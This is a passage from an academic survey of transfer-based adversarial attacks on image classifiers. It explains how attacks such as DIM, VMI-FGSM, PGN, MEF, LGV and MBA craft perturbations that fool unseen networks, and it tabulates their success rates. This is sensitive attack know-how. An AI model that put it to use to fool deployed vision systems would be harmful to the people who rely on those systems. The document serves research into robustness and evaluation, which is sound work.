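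The input-diversity attack, usually called DIM, applies the recipe with almost no extra computation. With a fixed probability, it randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. It computes one gradient per step, so the averaging takes place across steps as the transformation changes. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that, with Inception v3 as the surrogate and $\epsilon=16$, DIM fooled Inception v4 72.2% of the time, against 51.0% for MI-FGSM. Extra computation cannot explain the gain, because MI-FGSM also needs one gradient per step.

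The translation-invariant attack, TIM, averages over shifted copies of the image. Let $S_{ij}$ shift an image by $i$ pixels across and $j$ down. Differentiating the loss on the shifted copy gives the gradient at that copy, moved back by the same amount. If small shifts hardly change the gradient apart from its position, the weighted average over all shifts becomes

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,S_{-i,-j}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big) = W * \nabla_x L(f(x),y),$$

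where $*$ is convolution with a small kernel $W$, often 7 by 7. One gradient, blurred, stands in for dozens. In the tests by Ge's group the blur did nothing for transfer to Inception v4 (51.6%, against MI-FGSM's 51.0%), but against an Inception-ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training it raised success from 10.9% to 20.5%. So the benefit depends on which differences between surrogate and target the averaging happens to cover. The scale-invariant method, SIM, instead averages gradients over copies with their pixel values divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and costs five gradients a step.

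### Variance tuning

VMI-FGSM, which later papers use as a standard baseline, comes from Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*. They borrowed the idea from methods that speed up the training of networks by making noisy gradients steadier. At each step the attack samples $n=20$ points around the current example and records how their average gradient differs from the gradient at the example itself:

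$$V(x_t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f(x_t+u_i),y) - \nabla_x L(f(x_t),y), \qquad u_i\sim\mathcal{U}[-1.5\epsilon,\,1.5\epsilon]^d .$$

The next step adds this correction to the new gradient before the momentum update:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)+V(x_{t-1})}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)+V(x_{t-1})\|_1}.$$

What Wang and He call the gradient variance, $V$, is the neighbourhood average of the gradient minus the raw gradient, with nothing squared. The attack adds $V(x_{t-1})$ to the current gradient, so it uses the previous step's neighbourhood average plus the change in the raw gradient since then. If it used $V(x_t)$ instead, the raw gradient would cancel, leaving exactly Wu's attack with uniform noise and momentum. With $\epsilon=16$, the noise runs from $-24$ to $24$, so its standard deviation is $24/\sqrt{3}$, or 13.9, close to Wu's 15.

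Wang and He compared their attack with MI-FGSM at the same number of steps, so their attack used 21 times as many gradients. Their results don't show how much of its performance comes from the form of the correction and how much from the averaging inside it.

### Why averaging favours flat maxima

A Taylor expansion gives another reading of noise averaging. For small noise, with $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at $x$,

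$$L(x+\xi) \approx L(x) + \nabla L(x)\cdot\xi + \tfrac12\,\xi^{\top}H\,\xi .$$

The noise has mean zero, so the middle term averages to zero. Its components are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, so $\mathbb{E}[\xi_i\xi_j]$ is $\sigma^2$ when $i=j$ and zero otherwise, and only the diagonal of $H$ survives:

$$L_\sigma(x) \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

The trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. At a maximum they are all negative or zero, and a sharp peak has a very negative trace, so smoothing lowers it the most. For example, with $\sigma=1$, smoothing lowers a peak of height 10 and trace $-8$ to 6, but a peak of height 8 and trace $-1$ only to 7.5. The attack then selects the flatter peak, even though it was originally lower. This helps the attack transfer if the sharp peak exists only in the surrogate and the broad one is shared by many networks.

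This argument relies on a quadratic approximation, but the noise in these attacks is about as large as the perturbation itself, far beyond the range where that approximation is reliable. Averaging over noise also cancels the linear term, so slope does not affect the smoothed loss, and smoothing raises the loss where it curves upward. Averaging therefore favours flatter peaks over sharper ones, but it does not favour flat regions in general.

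### Attacks that seek flatness directly

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022) made flatness an explicit goal in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*. Their attack, RAP, maximises the lowest loss in a neighbourhood of the example. This takes a lot of computation, because every step includes a small reverse attack to find that lowest loss.

Ge and colleagues penalised slope instead. Their method, PGN (penalising gradient norm), draws a random point $x'$ near the example and maximises

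$$L(x') - \lambda\,\|\nabla L(x')\|_2 .$$

The gradient of the penalty involves $H$, which is far too large to compute for an image. But an attack needs only $H$ times one vector, and two ordinary gradients can approximate that. Let $v = -\nabla L(x')/\|\nabla L(x')\|_2$ point downhill. Then

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(x'+\alpha v)-\nabla L(x')}{\alpha},$$

and the gradient of the whole objective becomes

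$$\nabla L(x') + \lambda Hv \approx (1-\delta)\,\nabla L(x') + \delta\,\nabla L(x'+\alpha v), \qquad \delta=\lambda/\alpha$$

Here $\delta$ is a weight, not the perturbation, and a value of one half worked best in the PGN tests. With that weight, PGN takes the mean of the gradient at a random point and the gradient at a point slightly downhill from it. Each step averages this mean over 20 random points.

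Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, proposed the attack now known as MEF (maximin expected flatness). It scores a neighbourhood by the mean of the losses at $n$ random points minus a multiple of their standard deviation, after moving each point to a nearby place where that score is low:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\min_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\gamma}\;\Big[\operatorname{mean}_i L(x_i') - \lambda\,\operatorname{std}_i L(x_i')\Big].$$

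To avoid paying for the inner minimisation, the attack moves each point by $\gamma=0.15\epsilon$ in a direction taken from gradients of the two previous steps. Qiu's group linked this to PGN. If the neighbourhood is small and the inner move is dropped, the standard deviation of the loss under uniform noise of half-width $a$ is about $\|\nabla L\|_2\,a/\sqrt{3}$, which is a penalty on slope. (The paper's version has an extra factor of $\sqrt{d}$, which disappears because the pixels' noise is independent. It would only rescale $\lambda$.)

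| Attack | Random points per step | Standard deviation of the noise, 255 scale | Gradients in the usual setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, noise averaging | 20 | 15 | 100 |
| VMI-FGSM | 20 | 13.9 | 210 |
| PGN | 20 | 27.7 | 400 |
| MEF | 20 | 18.5 | 200 |

All four attacks average gradients at 20 random points per step, sampled with noise roughly as large as the perturbation budget, and they differ in what they add to that average. Wang and colleagues rank MEF first and PGN second among the gradient-based attacks in their survey.

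### Does flatness explain transfer?

The most direct evidence for flatness comes from Qiu's group. They made examples from 100 images with nine attacks, then measured how much the surrogate's loss varied around each example and how often the examples transferred. Attacks that ended in flatter places transferred better, and the rank correlations between unevenness and transfer, recomputed from the published figures, lie between $-0.87$ and $-0.95$. (The paper gives one of them as a perfect $-1$, though one attack is out of order.)

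On Inception v3, the standard deviation of the loss fell by only 4% from the worst attack to the best, while transfer rose from 48.5% to 92.1%. The other measure, average slope, varied far more but ranked RAP incorrectly. On ResNet-50, RAP's examples had a slope of 0.065 and PGN's 0.100, yet PGN transferred 89.4% of the time and RAP 79.6%. VNI-FGSM, a variant of VMI-FGSM, had a slope five times RAP's and still transferred better than RAP. The gap between RAP and PGN was wider across families of networks. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested examples made on Inception v3 against the vision transformer ViT-B/16, where RAP succeeded 23.7% of the time and PGN 50.7%.

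A correlation across methods also doesn't establish the direction of the effect. Averaging over noise could remove irregularities specific to the surrogate's loss surface, producing examples that transfer well and lie in flatter regions, even if flatness itself doesn't help. Testing this requires an experiment that changes only the flatness penalty. Ge and colleagues came close by keeping the loss at the example itself and adding a penalty on the slope at one random neighbour. This raised average transfer success by 5.3 percentage points for I-FGSM and 7.2 for MI-FGSM. It is the best sign that flatness has an effect of its own, although the penalised attacks also used more computation. The complete PGN attack beat MI-FGSM by about 39 points on average from the same surrogate. The effects may not be additive, but most of that gain probably came from sampling and averaging.

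The settings of the later attacks point the same way. Differentiating MEF's objective gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-\lambda z_i)\,\nabla L(x_i'), \qquad z_i = \frac{L(x_i')-\operatorname{mean}}{\operatorname{std}},$$

so the flatness term only shifts weight from points with high loss to points with low loss. Qiu's group set $\lambda=\alpha/T$ with $\alpha=1.6/255$, which is about 0.0006. A point one standard deviation above the mean then loses 0.06% of its weight, hardly enough to alter a step that keeps only the sign of the gradient. Their own tuning found that success fell for larger $\lambda$. At the published setting, MEF is in effect an average over 20 points that have each been pushed towards lower loss.

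Zhang's group argued that an example may rest on a small flat patch surrounded by steep loss, which they call deceptive flatness. To avoid this, they penalised both the spread of the loss and its slope. Their first version worked poorly, but it became strong when they added the gradients at three neighbouring points to the objective. Each of these gradients had a weight of 1, while the flatness terms had a weight of about 0.002, according to the printed settings. Again, most of the improvement seems to come from the plain sum of gradients. They also could not reproduce MEF's advantage. PGN scored almost the same on Inception v4 as in Qiu's tests (90.5% against 90.6%), but MEF fell from 91.2% to 82.5%.

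Theory offers little more support for the idea that flatness is enough to make an example transfer. In *Transferability Bound Theory*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2023) bounded the difference between an example's loss on the surrogate and its loss on the target. The bound depends on how much the two models differ on clean images, the slope at the example and the curvature there. The other two terms can be large even when the slope is small, so flatness in that sense does not guarantee transfer. They present this as a challenge to the common belief in flatness, but TPA, the attack they derive from the bound, penalises the gradient at random neighbours of the example, much as PGN does. They did not include PGN among their baselines. Lowering the upper bound also does not prove that the actual difference in loss has shrunk.

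Two later papers, *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* and *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), similarly qualify the belief that flatness helps transfer. They derive bounds in which it helps only if the discrepancy between surrogate and target stays limited. That discrepancy is likely to be large when a CNN stands in for a transformer, and smoothing on the CNN does not remove it. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) adds that the loss must also stay high. Flatness alone is not enough because a correctly classified image often starts in a flat region of low loss.

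### Learning a distribution

A distributional attack chooses a family of distributions and adjusts its parameters. The main difficulty is determining how the expected loss changes with the parameters, since the loss is computed on random draws. Three well-known methods from 2018 to 2020 handled this in different ways, and none was designed for pure transfer.

Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018) introduced *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, in which the distribution covers adversarial images for a whole data set. They represent this distribution with the images themselves, treating each image in a batch as a particle that can move within its own perturbation budget. A kernel, a function that is larger for closer pairs, makes each particle's step depend on the others. The gradient acts on the particles directly, with no distribution parameters to differentiate through. The method still produces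 one perturbation per image. The main tests measured attack strength on defended networks whose weights were available, not transfer to unseen networks.

Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NATTACK*, fitted a distribution for one image at a time. NATTACK draws $z=\mu+\sigma\xi$ from a Gaussian, maps it to valid pixel values with a smooth function, and clips the result to the budget. Let $F(z)$ be the attack objective after all this. The attacker cannot differentiate the target, but can differentiate the Gaussian density, which gives

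$$\nabla_\mu\,\mathbb{E}[F(z)] = \int F(z)\,\nabla_\mu\,\mathcal{N}(z;\mu,\sigma^2 I)\,dz = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(\mu+\sigma\xi)\,\xi\big].$$

The formula moves the mean towards the random directions that scored well. It needs only values of $F$, which the attack gets by sending every draw to the target and reading its scores. NATTACK is therefore a query-based attack, so its success rates are not direct evidence about transfer.

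When $F$ is smooth, integration by parts turns the right-hand side into $\mathbb{E}[\nabla F(\mu+\sigma\xi)]$, which is Wu's noise-averaged gradient, estimated from scores instead of derivatives. NATTACK keeps $\sigma$ fixed and learns only $\mu$, so it maximizes the same kind of smoothed loss. Unlike Wu's attack, which returns one point, NATTACK can draw examples from the Gaussian.

Adversarial distributional training, or ADT, is a defence. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* because ordinary adversarial training shows the network only the one perturbation that a particular attack happens to find. ADT trains the weights $\theta$ against a distribution $p_i$ of perturbations for each of the $M$ training images:

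$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\;\max_{p_i}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_i}\big[L(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i)\big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{H}(p_i)\Big\}.$$

$\mathcal{H}(p)=-\mathbb{E}_p[\log p(\delta)]$ is the entropy, which is large when the distribution is spread out. In the simplest version each pixel's perturbation is

$$\delta_j=\epsilon\tanh(u_j),\qquad u_j = \mu_j+s_j r_j,\qquad r_j\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

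The function $\tanh$ lies between $-1$ and 1, so every draw respects the budget. All the randomness sits in $r$, which does not depend on the parameters. For a fixed draw, $\delta$ is an ordinary function of $\mu$ and $s$, and the chain rule carries the gradient through:

$$\frac{\partial\delta_j}{\partial\mu_j}=\epsilon\,(1-\tanh^2 u_j),\qquad \frac{\partial\delta_j}{\partial s_j}=\epsilon\,(1-\tanh^2 u_j)\,r_j .$$

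The same change of variables gives the entropy, up to a constant, as the sum over pixels of $\log s_j+\mathbb{E}[\log(1-\tanh^2 u_j)]$. As the width $s_j$ shrinks to zero, $\log s_j$ goes to minus infinity, which stops the distribution from collapsing.

ADT's experiments concern the robustness of the trained network. They do not show that drawing from a distribution makes examples transfer better.

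### Why the best distribution is usually a single point

ADT needs the entropy term for a reason that applies to every distributional attack. Write $\ell(\delta)$ for the loss at a perturbation $\delta$ and $\ell_{\max}$ for its largest value within the budget. For any distribution $p$ over allowed perturbations,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[\ell(\delta)] = \int \ell(\delta)\,dp(\delta) \le \int \ell_{\max}\,dp(\delta) = \ell_{\max}.$$

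Equality holds only if $p$ puts all its probability on perturbations that reach $\ell_{\max}$, as a point mass on one of them does. The expected loss is linear in $p$, so an equal mixture of two distributions gives exactly the average of their expected losses, which cannot exceed the larger of the two. An attacker who can choose any distribution and maximises only the expected loss can therefore always do as well with a single worst-case perturbation.

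The same is true with more surrogates, because the average loss of an ensemble is also a function of $\delta$. It is also true for the attacker's final objective, the share $s(\delta)$ of unseen networks that $\delta$ fools. The average success of a random draw is $\int s(\delta)\,dp(\delta)$, which cannot exceed the success of the best single perturbation. A distribution can raise the success of one draw only because the attacker doesn't know $s$.

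An entropy term breaks the linearity. The best distribution is then

$$p^*(\delta)=\frac{e^{\ell(\delta)/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad Z=\int e^{\ell(\delta)/\lambda}\,d\delta,$$

with the integral taken over the budget. To see why, substitute $\ell=\lambda\log p^*+\lambda\log Z$ into the objective. It becomes $\lambda\log Z$ minus $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $p$ from $p^*$, a measure of difference that is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. As $\lambda$ shrinks, $p^*$ gathers around the worst perturbations, and as $\lambda$ grows, it approaches uniform noise. The spread therefore comes from the researcher's choice of $\lambda$ as much as from anything in the network.

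Restricting the family of distributions also prevents collapse. A Gaussian of fixed width cannot become a point, so its best mean maximises the loss smoothed by that Gaussian. Without a fixed width or an entropy term, the width can shrink to zero. ANDA, a later attack that fits a Gaussian to the gradients from its own steps, avoids collapse by estimating the spread rather than optimising it.

A learned distribution is therefore justified only if it helps through smoothing, through diversity that some later use needs (such as training a defence), or through repeated draws. If the claimed benefit is smoothing, the equal-gradient baseline should also use noise of the same width.

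### One draw or many

Repeated draws can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose the first attack always returns the same perturbation for an image and fools the target on 60% of images. The others return a new perturbation each time and succeed on 40% of draws. For each image, let $q$ be the chance that one draw works. With $K$ independent draws, the chance that at least one works is $1-(1-q)^K$, and the reported rate is the average of this over images. That average depends on how $q$ varies between images:

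| Draws $K$ | One fixed perturbation (%) | New draws, $q=0.4$ on every image (%) | New draws, $q=0.8$ on half the images and 0 on the rest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 64 | 48 |
| 5 | 60 | 92.2 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 60 | 99.4 | 50.0 |

The two random attacks have the same average success per draw, but only one overtakes the fixed attack, at the second draw. The other never does, because it fails on half the images regardless of the number of draws. Real distributions probably lie between these cases. Draws clustered around one mean tend to fail together because they share most of the perturbation, so the any-draw rate cannot be calculated from the per-draw rate by assuming $q$ is constant. It has to be measured by counting successes image by image.

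The two rates also suit different purposes. Someone measuring a network's robustness may reasonably count an image as broken if any of ten draws breaks it. An attacker under pure transfer who submits one image gets the per-draw rate, because they cannot identify a successful draw without feedback from the target. If a paper reports success over $K$ draws, it should also allow a single-perturbation attack $K$ attempts, for instance from different random starts or surrogates. Otherwise, the benefit of repeated attempts is counted as an advantage of the distribution.

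## 2020 to 2023: drawing surrogate networks from a distribution

Extra networks can cancel errors that averaging over noise does not, but training each one takes a lot of computation. Between 2018 and 2023, several groups looked for ways to get many networks with less computation, by randomly perturbing a trained network or by saving several sets of weights from one training run. From 2020, some of them justified this with Bayesian statistics.

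### The Bayesian argument

The fullest version of the argument is in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, by Martin Gubri and four colleagues. Suppose the attacker knows the target's architecture and training data but not its weights. The weights depend on chance in two ways, because training starts from random values and takes the images in random order. From the attacker's point of view they are a random variable. The best perturbation is then the one that does most harm on average over the weights the target might have:

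$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid D)}\big[p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\big]\;\approx\;\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p_{\theta_s}(y\mid x+\delta).$$

Here $p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ assigns to the correct class $y$, $p(\theta\mid D)$ is the posterior given the training data $D$, and $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_S$ are samples from it. The posterior depends on a prior, a distribution over the weights before seeing any data. Most networks are trained with weight decay, a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ on large weights, which for $M$ training images amounts to a Gaussian prior with variance $1/(M\lambda)$.

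The attacker wants the distribution of weights that training produces, and the posterior is only a substitute for it. Gubri's group relied on earlier evidence that the two are similar. But an attacker can sample from the training distribution exactly by training another network in the same way as the target. The group accepted that, under its assumptions, an ensemble of independently trained networks would be the best surrogate if computing power were unlimited. Approximating the posterior is therefore worthwhile only if it takes less computation, and the fairest test is to compare it with independently trained networks given the same amount of computation.

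Attacking many networks need not cost more than attacking one. Each step can use a fresh sample:

$$x_{t+1}=\text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_{\theta_t}(x_t),y)\big)\big\},\qquad \theta_t\sim p(\theta\mid D).$$

This takes $T$ gradients, the same as I-FGSM on one network, and the averaging happens across steps. It also no longer matters whether one averages probabilities or losses. For a single network, $\nabla(-\log p_\theta)=-\nabla p_\theta/p_\theta$, and $p_\theta$ is positive, so the gradients of $-\log p_\theta$ and $-p_\theta$ have the same signs and give the same step.

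### Ghost Networks

Surrogate networks take the least compute to produce when they need no further training. Li, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, randomly altered the inside of one trained network and called each altered version a ghost. They did not present this as sampling from a posterior, although one of their two methods, dropout, is also commonly used to roughly approximate a posterior.

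Dropout sets randomly chosen features to zero. In Inception networks, the attack does this at every block with probability $\Lambda$ and divides the surviving features by $1-\Lambda$, which keeps their expected size the same. ResNets have skip connections, which add each block's input $h_l$ to its output $F_l(h_l)$. There the attack rescales the input by a random factor:

$$h_{l+1}=\lambda_l h_l+F_l(h_l),\qquad \lambda_l\sim\mathcal{U}[1-\Lambda,\,1+\Lambda].$$

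Li and his co-authors chose $\Lambda$ so that accuracy fell by about 10%, which gave 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.006 for Inception v3. They tested on 5,000 images that all nine of their networks classified correctly, with $\epsilon=8$ and ten steps of MI-FGSM. The table gives average success on the eight networks other than the surrogate.

| Networks attacked | Gradients | From ResNet-50 (%) | From Inception v3 (%) |
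|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 10 | 29.4 | 13.7 |
| One ghost at every step | 10 | 17.4 | 5.6 |
| Ten ghosts, one per step | 10 | 39.4 | 17.6 |
| Ten ghosts, all at every step | 100 | 44.5 | 17.9 |
| 100 ghosts, ten new ones per step | 100 | 50.6 | 28.3 |

This is one of the few experiments that separate the effect of variety from the effect of computation. The last two attacks use the same number of gradients, but the one with more distinct ghosts does better by 6 points when the source network is ResNet-50 and by 10 when it is Inception v3. The gain cannot come from better individual networks, because a single ghost is a worse surrogate than the original.

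Ghost networks also compared well with independently trained networks. Attacking three separately trained ResNet-50s together succeeded 46.8% of the time on average. Attacking thirty ghosts of one of those networks, three at a time, succeeded 52.5% of the time with the same number of gradients and a third of the training. Both averages include one surrogate as a target, which raises them. Drawing the thirty ghosts from all three networks added only 1.8 points. The comparison somewhat favors the ghosts because it sets thirty different networks against three, but generating the ghosts required no extra training.

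Ghost networks improved transfer even when the ensemble already contained several architectures. They raised MI-FGSM's success rate on Inception v4 from 66.6% to 79.2% when the surrogates were five other architectures.

### Sampling weights during training

Gubri's group drew its networks from training itself. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, moves the weights downhill on a loss estimated from a small batch of images. Langevin sampling adds noise to each move:

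$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla U(\theta)+\sqrt{2\eta}\;\xi,\qquad U(\theta)=-\log p(D\mid\theta)-\log p(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise. Without the noise, the weights settle in a minimum of $U$. With it, and with small enough steps, they wander and spend time in each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. In practice a run may get stuck near one minimum. Cyclical stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (cSGLD) deals with this by periodically raising the learning rate, which moves the network elsewhere, and then lowering it again to collect samples.

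On ImageNet, the group ran five cycles of 45 epochs (passes through the training data) and saved three ResNet-50s per cycle. The targets were separately trained ResNet-50s, which is the case the Bayesian argument fits best. Every attack below used I-FGSM with 50 gradients and $\epsilon=4$.

| Surrogates | Training epochs | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One independent network | 130 | 57.8 |
| Two independent networks | 260 | 74.3 |
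| Fifteen cSGLD samples | 225 | 90.8 |
| Five independent networks | 650 | 92.8 |
| Fifteen independent networks | 1,950 | 98.3 |

Sampling with cSGLD gave almost the same result as five independently trained networks but took slightly less training than two. The fifteen cSGLD samples still did worse than fifteen independent networks, as expected if independent training is the ideal and cSGLD approximates it with less training.

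It's less clear that the Bayesian part of the method is responsible. Snapshot ensembles use similar cycles but add no noise and save one network per cycle. On ImageNet, the paper ranks snapshot ensembles and cSGLD together, ahead of two methods that collect networks around a single minimum. Visiting several minima may matter more than sampling each one correctly.

Input diversity, a baseline that uses DIM's random resizing and padding and needs no extra training, also did well. The next table uses ResNet-50 surrogates with the same amount of training, 135 epochs, and MI-FGSM with $\epsilon=4$. ResNeXt-50 is similar in architecture to ResNet-50, while MNASNet and EfficientNet-B0 are small CNNs.

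| Surrogate | ResNet-50 (%) | ResNeXt-50 (%) | DenseNet-121 (%) | MNASNet (%) | EfficientNet-B0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 55.1 | 38.5 | 28.2 | 27.6 | 16.3 |
| One ordinary network, input diversity | 82.5 | 69.7 | 57.8 | 56.0 | 38.6 |
| cSGLD samples | 82.9 | 70.4 | 66.4 | 56.7 | 36.0 |
| cSGLD samples, input diversity | 94.0 | 87.7 | 86.8 | 81.1 | 60.9 |

Randomly resizing the image improved transfer from a single network about as much as cSGLD did, except on DenseNet-121. The cSGLD paper's comparisons with plain I-FGSM therefore overstate how special the posterior is. But combining random resizing with cSGLD worked much better than either alone, so they probably correct different errors.

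### Fine-tuning a finished network

Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) then avoided most of the training with *LGV* (for "large geometric vicinity"). They took an ordinary trained ResNet-50 and trained it for ten more epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.05, which is half the rate its original training started with but high enough to push the network out of its minimum. They saved the weights four times per epoch and used one of the 40 resulting networks at each step of the attack. The extra epochs add less than 8% to the computation needed to train the original network.

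With 50 steps of I-FGSM and $\epsilon=4$, LGV raised success on a separately trained ResNet-50 from 45.3% to 95.4%, on DenseNet-201 from 17.5% to 69.3%, and on Inception v3 from 5.3% to 25.3%. Input diversity with momentum on the original network reached 81.2%, 49.3% and 19.4%. The cSGLD experiments used the same attack settings and also attacked ResNet-50, so they allow a rough comparison with independent training. Five independently trained networks reached 92.8% after 650 epochs, compared with LGV's 95.4% after 140. The test images differed, but LGV's were probably harder, because the single-network baseline was lower on them.

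Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, returned to an explicit posterior. Their method, known as MBA, places a Gaussian $\mathcal{N}(w,\sigma^2 I)$ around a network's weights $w$ and fine-tunes $w$ so that networks drawn from the Gaussian also classify well. Averaging the loss over many draws would be slow, so they minimise the worst loss near $w$ instead. To first order, with $L(w)$ the training loss and $v$ a change to the weights of length at most $\lambda$, that is

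$$\min_w\;\max_{\|v\|_2\le\lambda}\big[L(w)+v\cdot\nabla_w L(w)\big]=\min_w\;\big[L(w)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_w L(w)\|_2\big],$$

because the worst $v$ points along the gradient. This is the slope penalty of PGN, applied to the weights instead of the pixels. What MBA describes as fitting a posterior is therefore, in practice, training for a flat minimum. The width $\sigma$ is also a setting that the researchers chose, whereas in a true posterior the data and the prior would fix it.

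The full method adds SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights visited during fine-tuning. The attack then samples weights from a Gaussian centred on their average, with variance equal to SWAG's estimate plus $\sigma^2$. Fine-tuning lasts ten epochs, but each update needs two gradients, so it takes about as much computation as twenty ordinary epochs. The table shows results as the parts are added one at a time, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, I-FGSM as the attack and $\epsilon=8$.

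| Surrogate | ResNet-152 (%) | DenseNet-121 (%) | Inception v3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 29.2 | 35.6 | 15.6 |
| Random noise on its weights | 55.6 | 63.5 | 31.0 |
| Flatness fine-tuning, then random noise | 90.2 | 90.0 | 51.0 |
| Flatness fine-tuning with SWAG | 97.1 | 98.1 | 73.2 |

Untrained noise alone nearly doubled transfer, and fine-tuning added at least as much improvement. The full method succeeded 91.3% of the time on average across ten CNN targets, compared with 72.3% for LGV. It also beat cSGLD on four other architectures with $\epsilon=4$, for example by 80.3% to 61.5% on DenseNet-121. However, the cSGLD figures come from the earlier paper.

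The comparison with an ordinary ensemble is less informative because the ensemble's networks were not fine-tuned. Four networks of different architectures averaged 46.6% on seven targets, against 92.2% for MBA. Adding a second fine-tuned architecture to MBA raised its average only to 93.1%, but most targets were already close to 100%, which left little room for improvement. A better control would be an attack on several independent networks fine-tuned for flatness, using the same total compute.

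MBA as published in 2023 randomises only the weights. A follow-up, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023), also randomises the input and averages over both. Adding input randomness makes sense because input diversity worked well with cSGLD, but it makes any gain harder to attribute to the posterior.

### Targets outside the posterior

The Bayesian argument does not extend to targets with a different architecture. A posterior over ResNet-50's 25.6 million weights describes only networks with that architecture, so it gives a vision transformer no probability. The argument alone therefore gives no reason to expect that minimising the expected success of ResNet-50s will also fool a transformer.

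Gubri's group tried to repair this by giving each candidate architecture $a$ a prior probability and averaging over architectures too:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\sum_a p(a\mid D)\,p(y\mid x,D,a),\qquad p(a\mid D)\propto p(D\mid a)\,p(a).$$

The repair covers only architectures on the attacker's list. The experiments gave every listed architecture equal weight and left out the target's, which therefore still had zero probability. The formula is also doubtful in principle, because it favours the architecture that best explains the training labels, while a target's owner may have chosen an architecture for its speed or out of habit. *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* quotes the standard warning that Bayesian averaging assumes the true model is among the candidates, and that ordinary ensembles may do better when it is not.

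With four architectures as surrogates and a fifth held out as the target, cSGLD still beat one ordinary network per architecture on all five ImageNet targets, using the same amount of computation for training and for the attack. On EfficientNet-B0, the hardest target, the success rate was 79.4% with cSGLD and 49.7% with the ordinary networks. The results on CIFAR-10 were weaker. With VGG-19 held out, cSGLD reached 45.2%, compared with 45.6% for one ordinary network per architecture and 59.1% for four independent networks per architecture, which took four times as much training.

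Sampling did not help most when the target shared the surrogate's architecture, as it should have if covering the target were what mattered. In the MI-FGSM results above, cSGLD added 28 points on ResNet-50, the surrogate's own architecture, but 32 on ResNeXt-50 and 38 on DenseNet-121. With MNASNet as the surrogate and I-FGSM as the attack, cSGLD lowered success on another MNASNet from 29.2% to 25.3% and left success on ResNet-50 almost unchanged, at 6.8% against 6.5%. In that test, the choice of architecture affected success far more than sampling its weights did.

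Sampling the posterior more accurately does not necessarily produce better surrogates either. On MNIST, Gubri's group tested Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow method that many researchers treat as the standard for accuracy. Adversarial examples made with HMC-sampled networks fooled a separately trained network of the same small design 1.2% of the time, compared with 58.8% for examples made with one ordinary network and 61.8% for those made with cSGLD. The HMC attack may have failed because about 86% of the networks' gradients were vanishingly small, but so were 78% of the ordinary networks' gradients.

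Transformers are the hardest test. Li, Guo and colleagues attacked four of them with ResNet-50 surrogates and $\epsilon=8$:

| Surrogate | ViT-B (%) | DeiT-B (%) | Swin-B (%) | BEiT (%) | Average of ten CNNs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 4.7 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 27.7 |
| LGV | 11.2 | 20.0 | 12.1 | 11.7 | 72.3 |
| MBA | 21.7 | 43.5 | 21.8 | 29.8 | 91.3 |

The improvement on transformers is real, but it cannot come from the posterior covering them, because the surrogates are all CNNs. Even the best of these attacks failed on more than half the images for every transformer, while fooling the CNNs on nearly all of them. This is roughly what one would expect from the earlier example with shared and private gradients.

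### What could carry transfer to other architectures

Three explanations remain: the networks may rely on the same image features, sampling may find flatter regions of weight space, or averaging may simply give smoother gradients. Gubri and colleagues ran the experiments that best distinguish these explanations. In the table, every surrogate is a version of ResNet-50 and every attack uses 50 gradients.

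| Surrogate | ResNet-50 (%) | DenseNet-201 (%) | VGG-19 (%) | Inception v3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 45.3 | 17.5 | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| Original network, random noise on its weights | 60.6 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 6.6 |
| One network with the average of the 40 LGV weights | 84.9 | 44.2 | 42.4 | 12.2 |
| Averaged network, random noise on its weights | 90.2 | 49.9 | 47.4 | 13.5 |
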